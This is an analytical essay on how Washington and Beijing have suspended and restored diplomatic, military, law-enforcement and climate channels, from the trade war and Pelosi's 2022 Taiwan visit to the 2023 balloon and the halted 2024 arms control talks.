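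Filter's *Trump Calls China's Fentanyl Regulation Promise a "Game Changer." It's Not* warned that celebration was premature because nobody knew what the new rules would contain. China did bring fentanyl-related substances under control as a class from 1 May 2019. Jim Carroll, the White House drug policy director, later praised China for prosecuting fentanyl traffickers and described this as a step towards fulfilling Xi's promise.

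### Retaliation in kind

The trade negotiators needed far longer than 90 days. They seemed close to a deal in the spring of 2019, and *Is a Trade Deal Imminent?* (Glaser and Flaherty 2019) reported hopes of reaching one in May. Instead, the talks collapsed that month and Trump raised the tariff to 25 percent. He and Xi restarted the negotiations at the Osaka summit in June, and the two governments signed the "Phase One" deal on 15 January 2020. China's controls on fentanyl, which had taken effect days before the collapse, stayed in place.

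There is only weak evidence that the trade war alone made Beijing suspend other dialogues. The economic dialogue had stalled before the main tariffs, two others lapsed without explanation, and Beijing tied its military cancellations to US sanctions over Russian weapons. Despite the tariffs, the two armed forces began an eight-day disaster relief exercise in Nanjing, China, on 13 November 2018.

Beijing also kept other disputes from disrupting the trade talks. On the day of the Buenos Aires dinner, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Washington's request. China demanded her release and on 8 December summoned the American and Canadian ambassadors. Two days later Liu He spoke by telephone with Mnuchin and the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, about the next steps in the trade talks. On 12 December China bought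 more than 1.5 million tons of American soybeans.

A reasonable objection to this reading is that the same administration imposed the tariffs and the sanctions within days of each other, so Chinese leaders may have been reacting to American policy as a whole even though they named only one part of it. The Diplomat argued in October 2018 that the worsening relationship was now affecting talks in every field, whereas earlier quarrels had mostly damaged military contacts. The tension also reached the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that November, which ended without a joint statement for the first time. However, the summit's host thought the disputed text concerned reform of the World Trade Organization, so that dispute was still about trade.

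Beijing responded to tariffs with its own tariffs and a cancelled trade visit, and to sanctions on a military body by cancelling military meetings. It did not threaten to withdraw drug cooperation over either the tariffs or the sanctions. General anger does not easily explain this choice of targets.

China halted US warship visits to Hong Kong in December 2019 in response to an American law, not tariffs. On 27 November, after months of pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, Trump signed the Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act, which provided for sanctions on officials responsible for abuses there. On 2 December China's foreign ministry said it would stop reviewing requests for American warships and military aircraft to visit the city and would sanction several American non-governmental organisations. Trade negotiations continued, and the two countries signed a deal six weeks later.

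## Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and the eight countermeasures

During the trade war, Beijing usually retaliated in the field where Washington had acted. But in August 2022 it responded to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by halting cooperation on climate, drugs, crime and migration, as well as military talks. It published the measures as a numbered list, so readers can trace each one from its announcement to its end, if it ended.

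### The visit

Pelosi arrived in Taipei on 2 August and left the next day. She was the highest-ranking American politician to visit since Newt Gingrich, who was also Speaker when he went 25 years earlier. Chinese officials had warned Washington repeatedly, and Biden and Xi had spoken by telephone on 28 July. But Biden had no authority to stop her, as the Associated Press noted in *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022). In 1995, by contrast, the Clinton administration could have stopped Lee Teng-hui's trip to Cornell by refusing him a visa.

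China began live-fire exercises in six zones around Taiwan on 4 August and said that more than 100 warplanes and 10 warships took part in the first two days. It also fired ballistic missiles. Japan's defence ministry reported that five had landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone and that it believed four had flown over Taiwan, which China had apparently avoided doing in 1996. The White House summoned China's ambassador, Qin Gang, to protest. On 5 August Beijing imposed sanctions on Pelosi and her immediate family. According to Argus Media's *China halts US climate talks as Taiwan fallout worsens* (2022), Beijing announced its list of countermeasures within hours.

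### The eight measures

China cancelled three sets of military meetings in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The theatre commanders' talk was meant to connect the head of US Indo-Pacific Command with the generals who run China's regional commands. At the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, officials usually settle the details of planned exchanges before turning to policy disputes, according to Breaking Defense (2024). At meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, officers review recent close encounters between ships and aircraft and discuss how to avoid accidents.

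The other five measures suspended mostly civilian cooperation. To return illegal migrants, Chinese officials confirm the identity of people the United States wants to deport and issue their travel papers. Criminal legal assistance lets prosecutors in one country obtain evidence from the other. Cooperation against transnational crime covers joint police work on crimes such as people-smuggling and fraud. In counternarcotics, the two countries exchange leads on traffickers and shipments of drugs and the chemicals used to make them. The climate talks ran mainly between Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, and included a joint working group on cutting methane.

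The table shows how many months passed between 5 August 2022 and the first known meeting, flight or agreement that reopened each channel. Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, in November 2022 and in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023.

| Measure | What reopened the channel | Months | Where the two sides agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talk cancelled | Video call on 9 September 2024 | 25 | Woodside |
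| DPCT cancelled | Talks at the Pentagon on 8–9 January 2024 | 17 | Woodside |
| MMCA meetings cancelled | Working group in Honolulu on 3–4 April 2024 | 20 | Woodside |
| Return of illegal migrants suspended | Deportation flight to Shenyang on 30 March 2024 | Almost 20 | Unannounced; ministers had met in Vienna in February 2024 |
| Criminal legal assistance suspended | No announced restart | – | – |
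| Cooperation on transnational crime suspended | No announced general restart, but joint work against people-smugglers by July 2024 | – | – |
| Counternarcotics suspended | Agreement between the presidents in November 2023 | 15 | Woodside |
| Climate talks suspended | Agreement between the presidents in November 2022 | 3 | Bali |

The Diplomat read the ministry's "suspending" as a sign that a halt could be temporary and treated its "canceling" of military dialogues as a dangerous step. The Chinese text allows a milder reading. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan*, a translation by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, renders the first item as the cancellation of a "phone call" and the next two as the cancellation of a "working meeting" and a "meeting". People cancel meetings and suspend activities, so the verbs may not indicate how long Beijing meant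 each halt to last. All three military channels resumed on dates that are easy to establish, while some of the suspended ones never clearly did.

The table understates the gap for two of the military channels. The DPCT last met in September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024), and the MMCA working group in December 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). Each went more than 27 months between meetings. Beijing had also stopped many in-person meetings during the Covid-19 pandemic, long before Pelosi's trip. Both forums used to meet about once a year, so each probably missed two rounds because of the measures.

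The theatre commanders' talk that Beijing cancelled may never have taken place before. Admiral John Aquilino, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in March 2023 that China had left his request to speak to two theatre commanders unanswered for a year and a half, according to Defense News' *US, Chinese commands in Pacific aren't talking, says Indo-Pacific boss* (2023). He had therefore asked in about September 2021, eleven months before the visit. When his successor, Samuel Paparo, finally spoke to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command, Chinese authorities described the call as the first of its kind, according to the Taipei Times (2024). CBS News' *U.S. and Chinese military commanders hold rare phone call to avoid miscalculation* (2024) describes it as the first in several years. On either account, Beijing gave up very little by cancelling the talk, and Washington lost the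 prospect of a line it had not been able to use.

China "quietly resumed" cooperation on migrants, according to VOA's *China resumes cooperating with US on illegal migration*, but an Associated Press report carried by Newsday said it was unclear when. The US homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had met China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, in Vienna in February 2024, according to John Ai's *Talks between Washington and Beijing over the repatriation of Chinese migrants*. A small charter flight landed in Shenyang at the end of March. An unannounced restart may have suited Beijing, because Washington could not undo Pelosi's visit and a formal resumption would have raised the question of what had changed.

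By November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security, which had just sent its third large deportation flight to China in under six months, was describing continuing joint work with China against smuggling networks (DHS, 2024). That work restored one part of the cooperation on transnational crime. Neither government appears to have declared the rest of that cooperation, or criminal legal assistance, formally resumed. Both kinds of cooperation may continue case by case, which would be hard for outsiders to see.

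### Why Beijing chose these subjects

The Diplomat pointed out that the list covered top priorities of the Biden administration. Kerry was the only cabinet-level member of the administration who had visited China, and he had gone twice. Both Trump and Biden had pressed Beijing for help against fentanyl. American officials also wanted to settle the cases of citizens detained in China or barred from leaving, and had reported some progress. China let two Americans go home in September 2021, after years of requests, and a third in November. The Diplomat expected the suspension of legal cooperation to stall such cases again.

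A government loses little by halting work that the other side values more, which explains the civilian measures better than the military ones. An accidental clash near Taiwan would hurt both countries, and The Diplomat judged that stopping defence officials from working out how to communicate harmed Beijing as much as Washington. Habit better explains the military measures. During its freeze on military contacts in 2010, China called off a visit by Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who complained that progress had "been held hostage" only in the military field. Gates went to China in January 2011. In 2022 Beijing halted military contacts again, along with five other kinds of cooperation.

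Domestic politics also gave Chinese leaders a reason to act. Xi expected a third term as leader at a Communist Party congress later that year, and the economy was doing badly. The Associated Press reported that the party had been stoking nationalism. The Chinese public could see a broad list of measures, whatever effect it had in Washington.

The threat had an obvious weakness as a deterrent, because Pelosi decided on the trip but did not run any of the channels that Beijing closed. China's embassy in Washington said it had warned "well in advance" that a visit would disrupt exchange and cooperation, according to China Daily. Pelosi went anyway. Chinese officials did not accept that Biden was unable to stop her. Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that a responsible United States would have stopped the Speaker early on, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson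 Hua Chunying’s Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022* (2022). If Beijing believed that, punishing the executive branch made sense, since it gave future presidents a reason to pressure future Speakers not to visit.

### What Beijing left alone

Beijing did not suspend economic and trade talks, which The Diplomat called arguably China's top priority in the relationship. It also kept its ambassador in Washington, unlike in 1995, when it recalled its ambassador. On 5 August, the day Beijing announced the countermeasures, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Wang Yi at a regional summit in Cambodia that the United States did not want escalation, according to the transcript in American Rhetoric's *Joint Press Conference with Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo* (2022). Biden and Xi met in person three months later.

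Even military contact did not stop completely. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in November 2022, and they agreed that operational commanders should talk. Arab News' *US-China conclude two days of military talks in Washington* (2024) describes a December 2023 call between the two countries' top officers as the first senior military communication since August 2022, which can be right only if talks between defense ministers are excluded.

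The list did not include any hotline either. But in February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon, Austin tried to telephone his counterpart and could not reach him. Beijing had already closed a channel in this way, without announcing it, when Aquilino made his request.

The Chinese embassy said that China would keep taking part in multilateral climate work. The measure therefore stopped climate talks with Washington but did not change China's role in the UN process.

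### Who was being punished

US officials' main complaint was that Beijing's retaliation harmed other countries too. Kerry said on 5 August that suspending climate cooperation "punishes the world, particularly the developing world", and Blinken repeated the line in Manila a day later. Blinken added that the two governments should not "hold hostage" work on global problems over their differences. White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre called the measures "fundamentally irresponsible" and said that Pelosi had had every right to go, citing Gingrich's visit as a precedent (White House, 2022).

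Hua called the countermeasures "justified, necessary and proportionate" and described them as a warning to those who had provoked China. She asked how Americans would react if one of their states seceded and another country armed and supported it. In Xinhua's *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension* (2022), her colleague Wang Wenbin called the one-China principle the political foundation of the relationship. On this view, the talks were lost because Washington had damaged the basis for cooperation. Xie, who had a cordial relationship with Kerry, held the United States "fully responsible", according to Caixin's *China’s Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing’s Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022). The embassy replied to Kerry, "The US cannot represent the whole world".

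Even before Pelosi's visit, Washington and Beijing disagreed about how to prevent conflict. Biden's officials often spoke of "guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict. In July 2022 Zhao Lijian replied that the three joint communiqués, which set out the two countries' understandings on Taiwan, already served as guardrails. Washington sees military talks as a safety device that becomes more necessary as relations get worse, while Beijing believes safety depends on American restraint over Taiwan, which talks cannot replace.

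Washington's argument is strongest on climate and military safety, where failure would harm third countries, and weaker on deportations and criminal evidence, which are services one government performs for another. Blinken overstated his case when he said that China was "refusing to engage" on the climate crisis, since Beijing had stopped only the bilateral talks. Beijing's reasoning explains why Chinese leaders were angry and thought Washington should face consequences, but not why a grievance over Taiwan should reduce work on methane, from which China would benefit too.

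### What the halts cost

The best-documented risk is in the air. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had logged about 300 unprofessional and potentially dangerous incidents since September 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* reports that the United States documented more than 180. The larger figure probably includes encounters with the aircraft of allies and partners.

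Neither figure measures the effect of the cancelled meetings. Both counts began almost a year before Pelosi's visit, and they come from only one of the two sides. The trend also counts against the idea that the safety talks were decisive. When the MMCA group met again in Honolulu in April 2024, a senior American military official said that unsafe encounters had already declined in recent months. He would not say why, but said that American behaviour had not changed. Chinese pilots had apparently become more careful before the talks resumed. Orders from above, perhaps after the Woodside summit, would explain that better than the talks would.

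In March 2023, General David Berger, commandant of the US Marine Corps, worried that a pilot or ship's captain would cause a collision and that officers would be "trying to unpack this" at two in the morning without a Chinese counterpart to call. An annual safety meeting would not have helped much then, but a working line between theatre commanders might have. Beijing had been ignoring the request for one since before the visit. Cancelling the MMCA meetings had a slower effect, because the misunderstandings behind earlier close encounters could recur. The forum is regular again, and the two sides have met twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report. The latest talks, in Shanghai, ran in parallel with a summit between Trump and Xi.

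Beijing stopped the climate talks less than 100 days before COP27, the UN climate summit of November 2022, as Volcovici (2022) noted in *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*. The two countries produced nearly 40 percent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions, and an understanding between them had made the Paris agreement of 2015 possible. In May, Kerry had praised the methane working group and hoped for progress within months. COP27 had already opened when the presidents met in Bali, so the halt covered almost the whole period in which the two envoys would have prepared for it.

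The damage from suspending the climate talks is hard to estimate. In *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key* (2022), Borenstein and Larson reported that experts expected it to depend on how long the rift lasted, and hoped that measures already under way in both countries would matter more than talks. Congress was then close to passing a large package of climate spending. The talks had also had limited success before the suspension. At the Glasgow summit in 2021, Kerry obtained a promise to work "with urgency" but did not persuade China to move away from coal much faster. The break was short, and Kerry later returned to China for a third visit.

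The two countries lost 15 months of joint work on drugs, and there is no good way to estimate how that affected shipments or deaths. Overdose deaths depend on traffickers in other countries and on treatment in the United States as well as on Chinese police. Washington had complained about China's implementation even while cooperation was officially in place, so some of what Beijing withdrew may have been of little value. China's 2019 controls on fentanyl-type substances were domestic law and stayed in force, but they did not cover most of the precursor chemicals that traffickers can buy to make fentanyl elsewhere. Stopping that trade depends on tracing particular sellers and shipments, which is harder when agencies stop exchanging leads.

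Migration is the clearest example of how a suspension can add little when China is already refusing to cooperate. A witness told the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024), citing a 2021 government report, that China had ignored more than 1,300 American requests for travel documents since October 2017, the month it agreed to set up a 30-day process for issuing them. The Diplomat reported signs of improvement before August 2022, however, and the suspension ended them.

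The United States then needed this cooperation much more. US border officials arrested more than 37,000 Chinese nationals on the southern border in 2023, ten times as many as the year before, according to ABC News' *US deports 116 Chinese migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years* (2024). The cooperation had modest value when Beijing suspended it, but a year later it had become an issue in an American presidential election. Even after Beijing relented, deportations to China remained few. The first large flight carried 116 people, and three flights of that size would carry about 350, roughly 1 percent of the 2023 arrests.

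## The 2023 balloon and other cutoffs made by Washington

By early 2023 Washington and Beijing had begun to repair the damage from Pelosi's visit. Biden and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Bali the previous November that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would go to Beijing to continue their discussions. He was due to leave on the evening of 3 February for the first visit by a secretary of state since October 2018, according to DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023). That morning he postponed the trip because a Chinese balloon was drifting across the United States. The next day a US fighter shot the balloon down, and Beijing refused a telephone call between the two defence ministers. Blinken reached Beijing four and a half months later, and the military line took more than twice as long to reopen.

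### From sighting to shooting down

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 January | NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, tracked the balloon near Alaska's Aleutian Islands |
| 31 January | The balloon re-entered US airspace from Canada over northern Idaho, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, told Biden about it |
| 1 February | A newspaper photographer in Montana took pictures of it, and the State Department summoned a senior Chinese diplomat |
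| 2 February | The Pentagon made the balloon public |
| 3 February | Blinken postponed his trip |
| 4 February | An F-22 shot the balloon down off South Carolina, and China refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin |

Biden wanted to shoot the balloon down as soon as he learned of it. According to CNN (2023), Austin and Milley advised him to wait, because its equipment was as big as three coach buses and the debris could kill people on the ground. The navy would also have a better chance of recovering the equipment intact if it fell into the sea. Their advice was sensible, but it left the balloon in plain view over the United States on the day Blinken was supposed to fly to China.

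China said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. US officials said it carried surveillance equipment and had small motors and propellers, so Beijing probably had some control over its path. Some also thought the timing was deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing's interests, since Xi himself had agreed to Blinken's planned visit.

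Blinken telephoned Wang Yi, by then the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, on the morning of 3 February. At a press conference afterwards, Blinken (2023) said that he would go to Beijing "when conditions allow" and that the two governments should keep their lines of communication open at all times. He did not say what Beijing had to do first. Beijing's first reply, published before the F-22 shot down the balloon, was also mild. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023) pointed out that neither side had ever announced a visit and said that China respected the American decision. It added that the presidents had agreed in Bali to maintain contact at all levels.

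### Secrecy and the visit

It is unclear whether the balloon itself or the publicity about it stopped Blinken's trip. Officials had kept quiet for nearly a week because they feared the news would derail the visit, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Washington Times (2023). The Arizona Daily Star credits Larry Mayer, a photographer at the *Billings Gazette*, with ending the secrecy. He had heard vague reports that the airspace around Billings was closed, saw a glowing orb and identified it through a telephoto lens. The next afternoon, Pentagon reporters got less than an hour's notice of an urgent briefing, according to the Washington Examiner's *China expresses surprise as 'spy balloon' floating over Montana casts shadow* (2023). An official told CNN that one reason for going public was that "people were just going to see the damn thing".

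NORAD had tracked the balloon since 28 January, but officers had seen others like it and attached little importance to this one until it turned back towards the United States. Biden learned of it on 31 January and kept it from the public for two days, so it is unfair to say he did so for nearly a week.

There is better evidence that officials worried about the effects of publicity. After Trump returned to office, two members of his administration described internal State Department records of 1 February 2023 to Fox News. By their account, Blinken told a senior Chinese diplomat that public disclosure could have "profound implications for our relationship" and that the incident might complicate his trip if not resolved quickly. Another official warned the Chinese that the longer the balloon stayed, the more likely the news was to come out. These descriptions come from political opponents, and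 Blinken's spokesperson said Blinken had argued strongly for telling the public. Both accounts may be accurate, since telling Beijing that publicity would endanger the visit was also a way of pressing it to remove the balloon from American airspace. If so, Washington had privately linked the trip to the balloon two days before it did so in public.

The Pentagon said that similar Chinese balloons had crossed the continental United States at least three times during Trump's first term. Defence officials called those flights brief and unimportant, according to OPB's *This wasn’t the first Chinese balloon over the US* (2023), and no diplomatic visit was cancelled over them. The 2023 balloon stayed much longer and passed near nuclear missile silos in Montana, so publicity was not the only difference. But Biden knew about the route on 31 January, and American diplomats still treated the trip as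 possible on 1 February, then gave up on it within a day of the Pentagon briefing.

Officials gave a diplomatic reason for the postponement, with one saying the balloon would have "significantly narrowed the agenda". That reason also depends on the balloon being public, since Blinken could have raised a secret balloon in private and moved on to other subjects. Because the balloon was public, he would have been shaking hands in Beijing while Americans watched it overhead. Trump and Nikki Haley, a former ambassador to the UN, were calling for Biden to shoot it down at once, and Treisman (2023), in *Blinken postpones his China trip after a Chinese balloon is spotted*, recorded criticism from Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House. The State Department consulted Congress before postponing the trip.

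The damage to American security seems to have been small. One official described the intelligence risks as "rather small to begin with", and the Pentagon said in June that it did not believe the balloon had gathered information as it crossed the country. Going ahead with the planned visit to China risked much more political damage at home. On 9 February the House voted unanimously to condemn China, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the balloon. In the earlier example of the drug talks, Beijing could find it worthwhile to halt something it valued because doing so won approval at home. Biden was in much the same position over the visit, which his officials had spent months preparing.

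### The call Beijing refused

Austin asked to speak to Defence Minister Wei Fenghe immediately after the F-22 fired. China declined, and the Pentagon disclosed the refusal three days later, according to CNN (2023). On 9 February, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue" by attacking a civilian airship, as Radio Free Asia reported in *China’s defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023).

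Refusing this call was not very dangerous. The balloon carried no crew and came down in American waters, and US diplomats had told their Chinese counterparts during the week that the United States would probably shoot it down. A defence hotline is meant to deliver that kind of warning. Washington worried about the precedent, because a collision between aircraft would leave no time to warn anyone beforehand.

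Beijing's stated reason for refusing to meet then changed to US sanctions. These could not explain the February refusal, because Washington had not sanctioned Wei. In March he was succeeded by Li Shangfu, who had been sanctioned in 2018 over Russian weapons. Austin proposed meeting Li in early June at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual conference of defence ministers in Singapore, but the Pentagon announced in late May that China had declined. According to BNN Bloomberg, China had earlier demanded that Washington lift the sanctions before any such meeting.

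In public, Chinese officials were vaguer. The foreign ministry said Washington must "correct its mistaken actions", according to South China Morning Post's *China says US must ‘correct its mistaken actions’*. Tan spoke of "wrong practices". Zuo Xiying, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, said this could refer to the sanctions on Li. He added other demands, including an end to arms sales to Taiwan, in a *China Daily* article that appeared as Asia News Network's *US urged to match its words with actions* (2023).

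The sanctions were a real obstacle, because a minister who meets as an equal with a government that has blacklisted him accepts a public humiliation. Stephen Roach, an American economist at Yale, asked how Washington could justify proposing such a meeting. American officials replied that the sanctions did not legally prevent one, which is true but does not address the humiliation.

But China was refusing meetings before Li's appointment. A senior US defence official told VOA (2023) that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for meetings or calls with senior leaders, and nearly ten at working level. The official called the latest reason one more in "a litany of excuses". That slightly overstates the pattern, because Austin had met Wei as recently as November 2022. Still, the sanctions cannot explain refusals that began before they applied to a defence minister,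 though they gave Beijing a reason to continue its existing policy.

Each side described the break differently. Austin shook hands with Li at a dinner in Singapore but later complained that a handshake was no substitute for talks. "Dialogue is not a reward," he said, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace (2023). Tan maintained that contacts between the two militaries had never been interrupted, although the three sets of meetings Beijing cancelled in August 2022 had still not resumed. China's embassy in Washington accused the Americans of asking to talk while sanctioning Chinese officials and companies, according to DW's *US defense chief slams China over rejected military talks*.

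Washington did not lift the sanctions while Li was minister. Beijing dismissed him in October 2023, and the following month the two presidents agreed at Woodside to restore military talks. Li's dismissal removed the stated obstacle without a concession from either side, so it is harder to know how much the summit itself achieved.

### Munich, Vienna, Beijing

Some diplomatic contact continued. In mid-February Wendy Sherman, Blinken's deputy, said that the two countries had "never stopped communicating", according to Dawn's *US says will preserve dialogue with China despite balloon rift*. On 18 February Blinken met Wang on the sidelines of a security conference in Munich and told him that the balloon was unacceptable and that nothing like it could happen again. Blinken said the next day that Wang had not apologised, in an interview published by Vote Smart as *Meet the Press* (2023).

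After the Munich meeting, senior US and Chinese officials held no substantial talks for nearly twelve weeks, until Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent more than eight hours with Wang in Vienna on 10 and 11 May. End (2023) described the Vienna talks as ending an unofficial pause in high-level contacts. According to *U.S., China look to move beyond balloon incident to stabilize ties* (Holland, Martina and Brunnstrom, 2023), Sullivan said the administration was "looking to move beyond" the balloon, and a US official said both sides saw the need to do so.

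Even the public summaries nearly matched. Washington called the talks "candid, substantive, and constructive", and Beijing used the same adjectives and added "in-depth" (The Diplomat, 2023). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023) reported an agreement to maintain this "strategic channel of communication".

It probably helped that neither government announced the Vienna talks beforehand, because nobody in Congress could demand an apology as a condition for holding them. At Munich, two weeks after an F-22 shot down the balloon, Blinken had to show Americans that he had confronted Wang. The balloon had also become less urgent by the time of the Vienna talks, and it is unclear from the evidence how much secrecy and the passage of time each contributed.

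Blinken travelled to Beijing in June and met Foreign Minister Qin Gang, Wang and, on 19 June, Xi. He and Xi agreed to "stabilize" relations, but Blinken did not secure his main request, the restoration of military contacts, as Lee (2023) reported. Brookings (2023) judged from the Chinese accounts that Beijing had been as keen as Washington to restore high-level exchanges, despite its harsh language before the visit. If so, diplomatic exchanges recovered because both governments wanted them, while only Washington was pressing to restore military contacts.

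### Washington's other cutoffs

The balloon postponement was the mildest of several American cutoffs since 1989.

| Cutoff | Stated reason | What stopped | Was there a way back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing | Arms sales and military visits, then all high-level exchanges | Yes for meetings, but Congress wrote the arms ban into law |
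| May 2018 | China's deployment of weapons in the South China Sea | China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise off Hawaii | On conditions that China has not met |
| July 2020 | China's new security law for Hong Kong | The Fulbright programme of academic exchanges with China and Hong Kong | A later president could restore it, but Biden did not |
| July 2020 | Alleged spying and theft of research | China's consulate in Houston | None stated; Beijing closed the US consulate in Chengdu in return |

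In 1989 President George H. W. Bush suspended high-level exchanges with China but kept the embassy in Beijing open. Within two weeks of the suspension, he secretly sent Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, to see Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. Americans learned of the trip only in December, after Scowcroft had made a second, public visit. Bush hid the first trip because Americans would have objected to it. In 2023 Biden's officials reportedly hid the balloon because public anger over it might have prevented a meeting with China.

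The secret trip kept communication with Deng open but did not quickly restore normal relations. No secretary of state visited Beijing until James Baker in November 1991. Defenders can say that a president needs some way to talk to a government he is punishing. Critics in Congress thought the trip had undercut the punishment, and its secrecy gave them grounds to distrust what Bush said about China afterwards.

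The cutoffs of 2018 and 2020 were narrower. Washington withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC in 2018, after China had taken part in 2014 and 2016, but military contact continued, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis visited Beijing the following month. Ending the Fulbright exchanges was closest to what Beijing did in 2022, because Washington stopped cooperation between scholars over a dispute about Hong Kong. The closure of China's Houston consulate was different because Washington said it was removing a harm, spying. Beijing retaliated in kind by closing the US consulate in Chengdu.

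### How the American cutoffs differ from Beijing's

Beijing's main suspensions were meant to influence later American decisions. In 1995 it wanted to prevent another visa for a Taiwanese president, and in 2022 it wanted future American governments to restrain House Speakers. Washington has more often used a cutoff to condemn something that had already happened. The RIMPAC decision is the main exception, since the Pentagon called on China to remove its weapons from the disputed islands. Punishment without a demand gives the other government little reason to change its conduct, but it is easier to end because neither side has to show that a demand was met. Blinken could go to Beijing without a Chinese apology because he had never made one a condition of the trip.

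Among Washington's cutoffs, only the 1989 freeze was comparable in breadth to Beijing's eight measures of 2022. The others stopped one thing at a time, but this comparison makes Washington look more restrained than it was. The United States has less need to punish Beijing by refusing to talk because it can use sanctions, export controls and tariffs against Chinese firms and officials. Beijing counts those measures as part of the same quarrel, as its embassy's complaint in June 2023 showed. The sanctions on Li were never meant to stop the defence ministers from meeting, but for some months they gave Beijing its best argument for refusing to meet.

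How cooperation resumes has depended largely on the legal form of the cutoff. Either government can reschedule a postponed visit with a telephone call. In March 2026, two weeks before Trump was due in Beijing, the White House said that China had agreed to postpone the trip, according to Reuters (2026). Trump cited the demands of the war with Iran, and China's embassy responded by praising meetings between heads of state. Trump made the trip in May. The delay was not a cutoff, since it was not a response to anything China had done, but its timeline was similar to that of Blinken's postponed visit.

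Cutoffs that Congress has written into law last much longer. In August 2018, three months after the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, Congress barred any new invitation unless the defence secretary certifies to it in writing that China has stopped building up land in the South China Sea and removed its weapons there. Beijing has no comparable constraint, and it let deportation flights resume in 2024 without announcing that anything had changed.

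## 2024: arms control talks suspended, AI talks not repeated

The Woodside summit of November 2023 mostly restored channels that Pelosi's visit and the balloon had closed. Biden and Xi also backed talks there on two dangerous technologies, nuclear weapons and AI. The two governments held each set of talks only once before Biden left office in January 2025. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry put the nuclear talks on hold and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, but neither government ever called off the AI talks.

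### One meeting on nuclear weapons

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, in Washington. It was the first such meeting between their governments in nearly five years, according to Hammer (2024) in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*. The agenda included the Non-Proliferation Treaty, export controls, chemical weapons and outer space, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). The United States mainly wanted China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to agree on practical ways of reducing risk. Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks* reported that the State Department was positive about the meeting but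 wished China had been more forthcoming. Nine days later, at Woodside, the two presidents agreed to continue working-level consultations on arms control, according to Arms Control Today's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*.

Washington then proposed better crisis communications, advance notice of long-range missile tests and steps to lower tension in space. In January 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the White House's top arms control official, said Washington was still waiting for a response. On 1 May the State Department told Hammer that China had declined another meeting. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for China's embassy, replied that Washington should stop its "megaphone diplomacy" and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them substantially. His reply, as Hammer reported it, did not mention Taiwan.

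### "Hold off discussion"

On 17 July a reporter from China News Service, a state news agency, asked the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian about the American complaints. Lin said that Washington had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's repeated protests and that this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere". China had therefore "decided to hold off discussion with the US on a new round of consultations", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). He blamed the United States entirely. He said China was willing to stay in contact on arms control, but Washington had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions", which he did not specify.

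Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, listed four sales that Washington had approved since the November meeting:

| Approval announced | Equipment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
| February 2024 | Military electronics and support | $75 million |
| 5 June 2024 | Spare parts for F-16 fighters | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Drones and loitering munitions, which circle before striking | $360 million |

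In April Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. Beijing had already responded directly to the arms sales on 12 July with countermeasures against six American military companies and five of their executives, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (2024). On 17 July Lin also announced visa restrictions on American officials in response to new American restrictions on Chinese officials. Only the arms control decision extended the Taiwan dispute to another subject.

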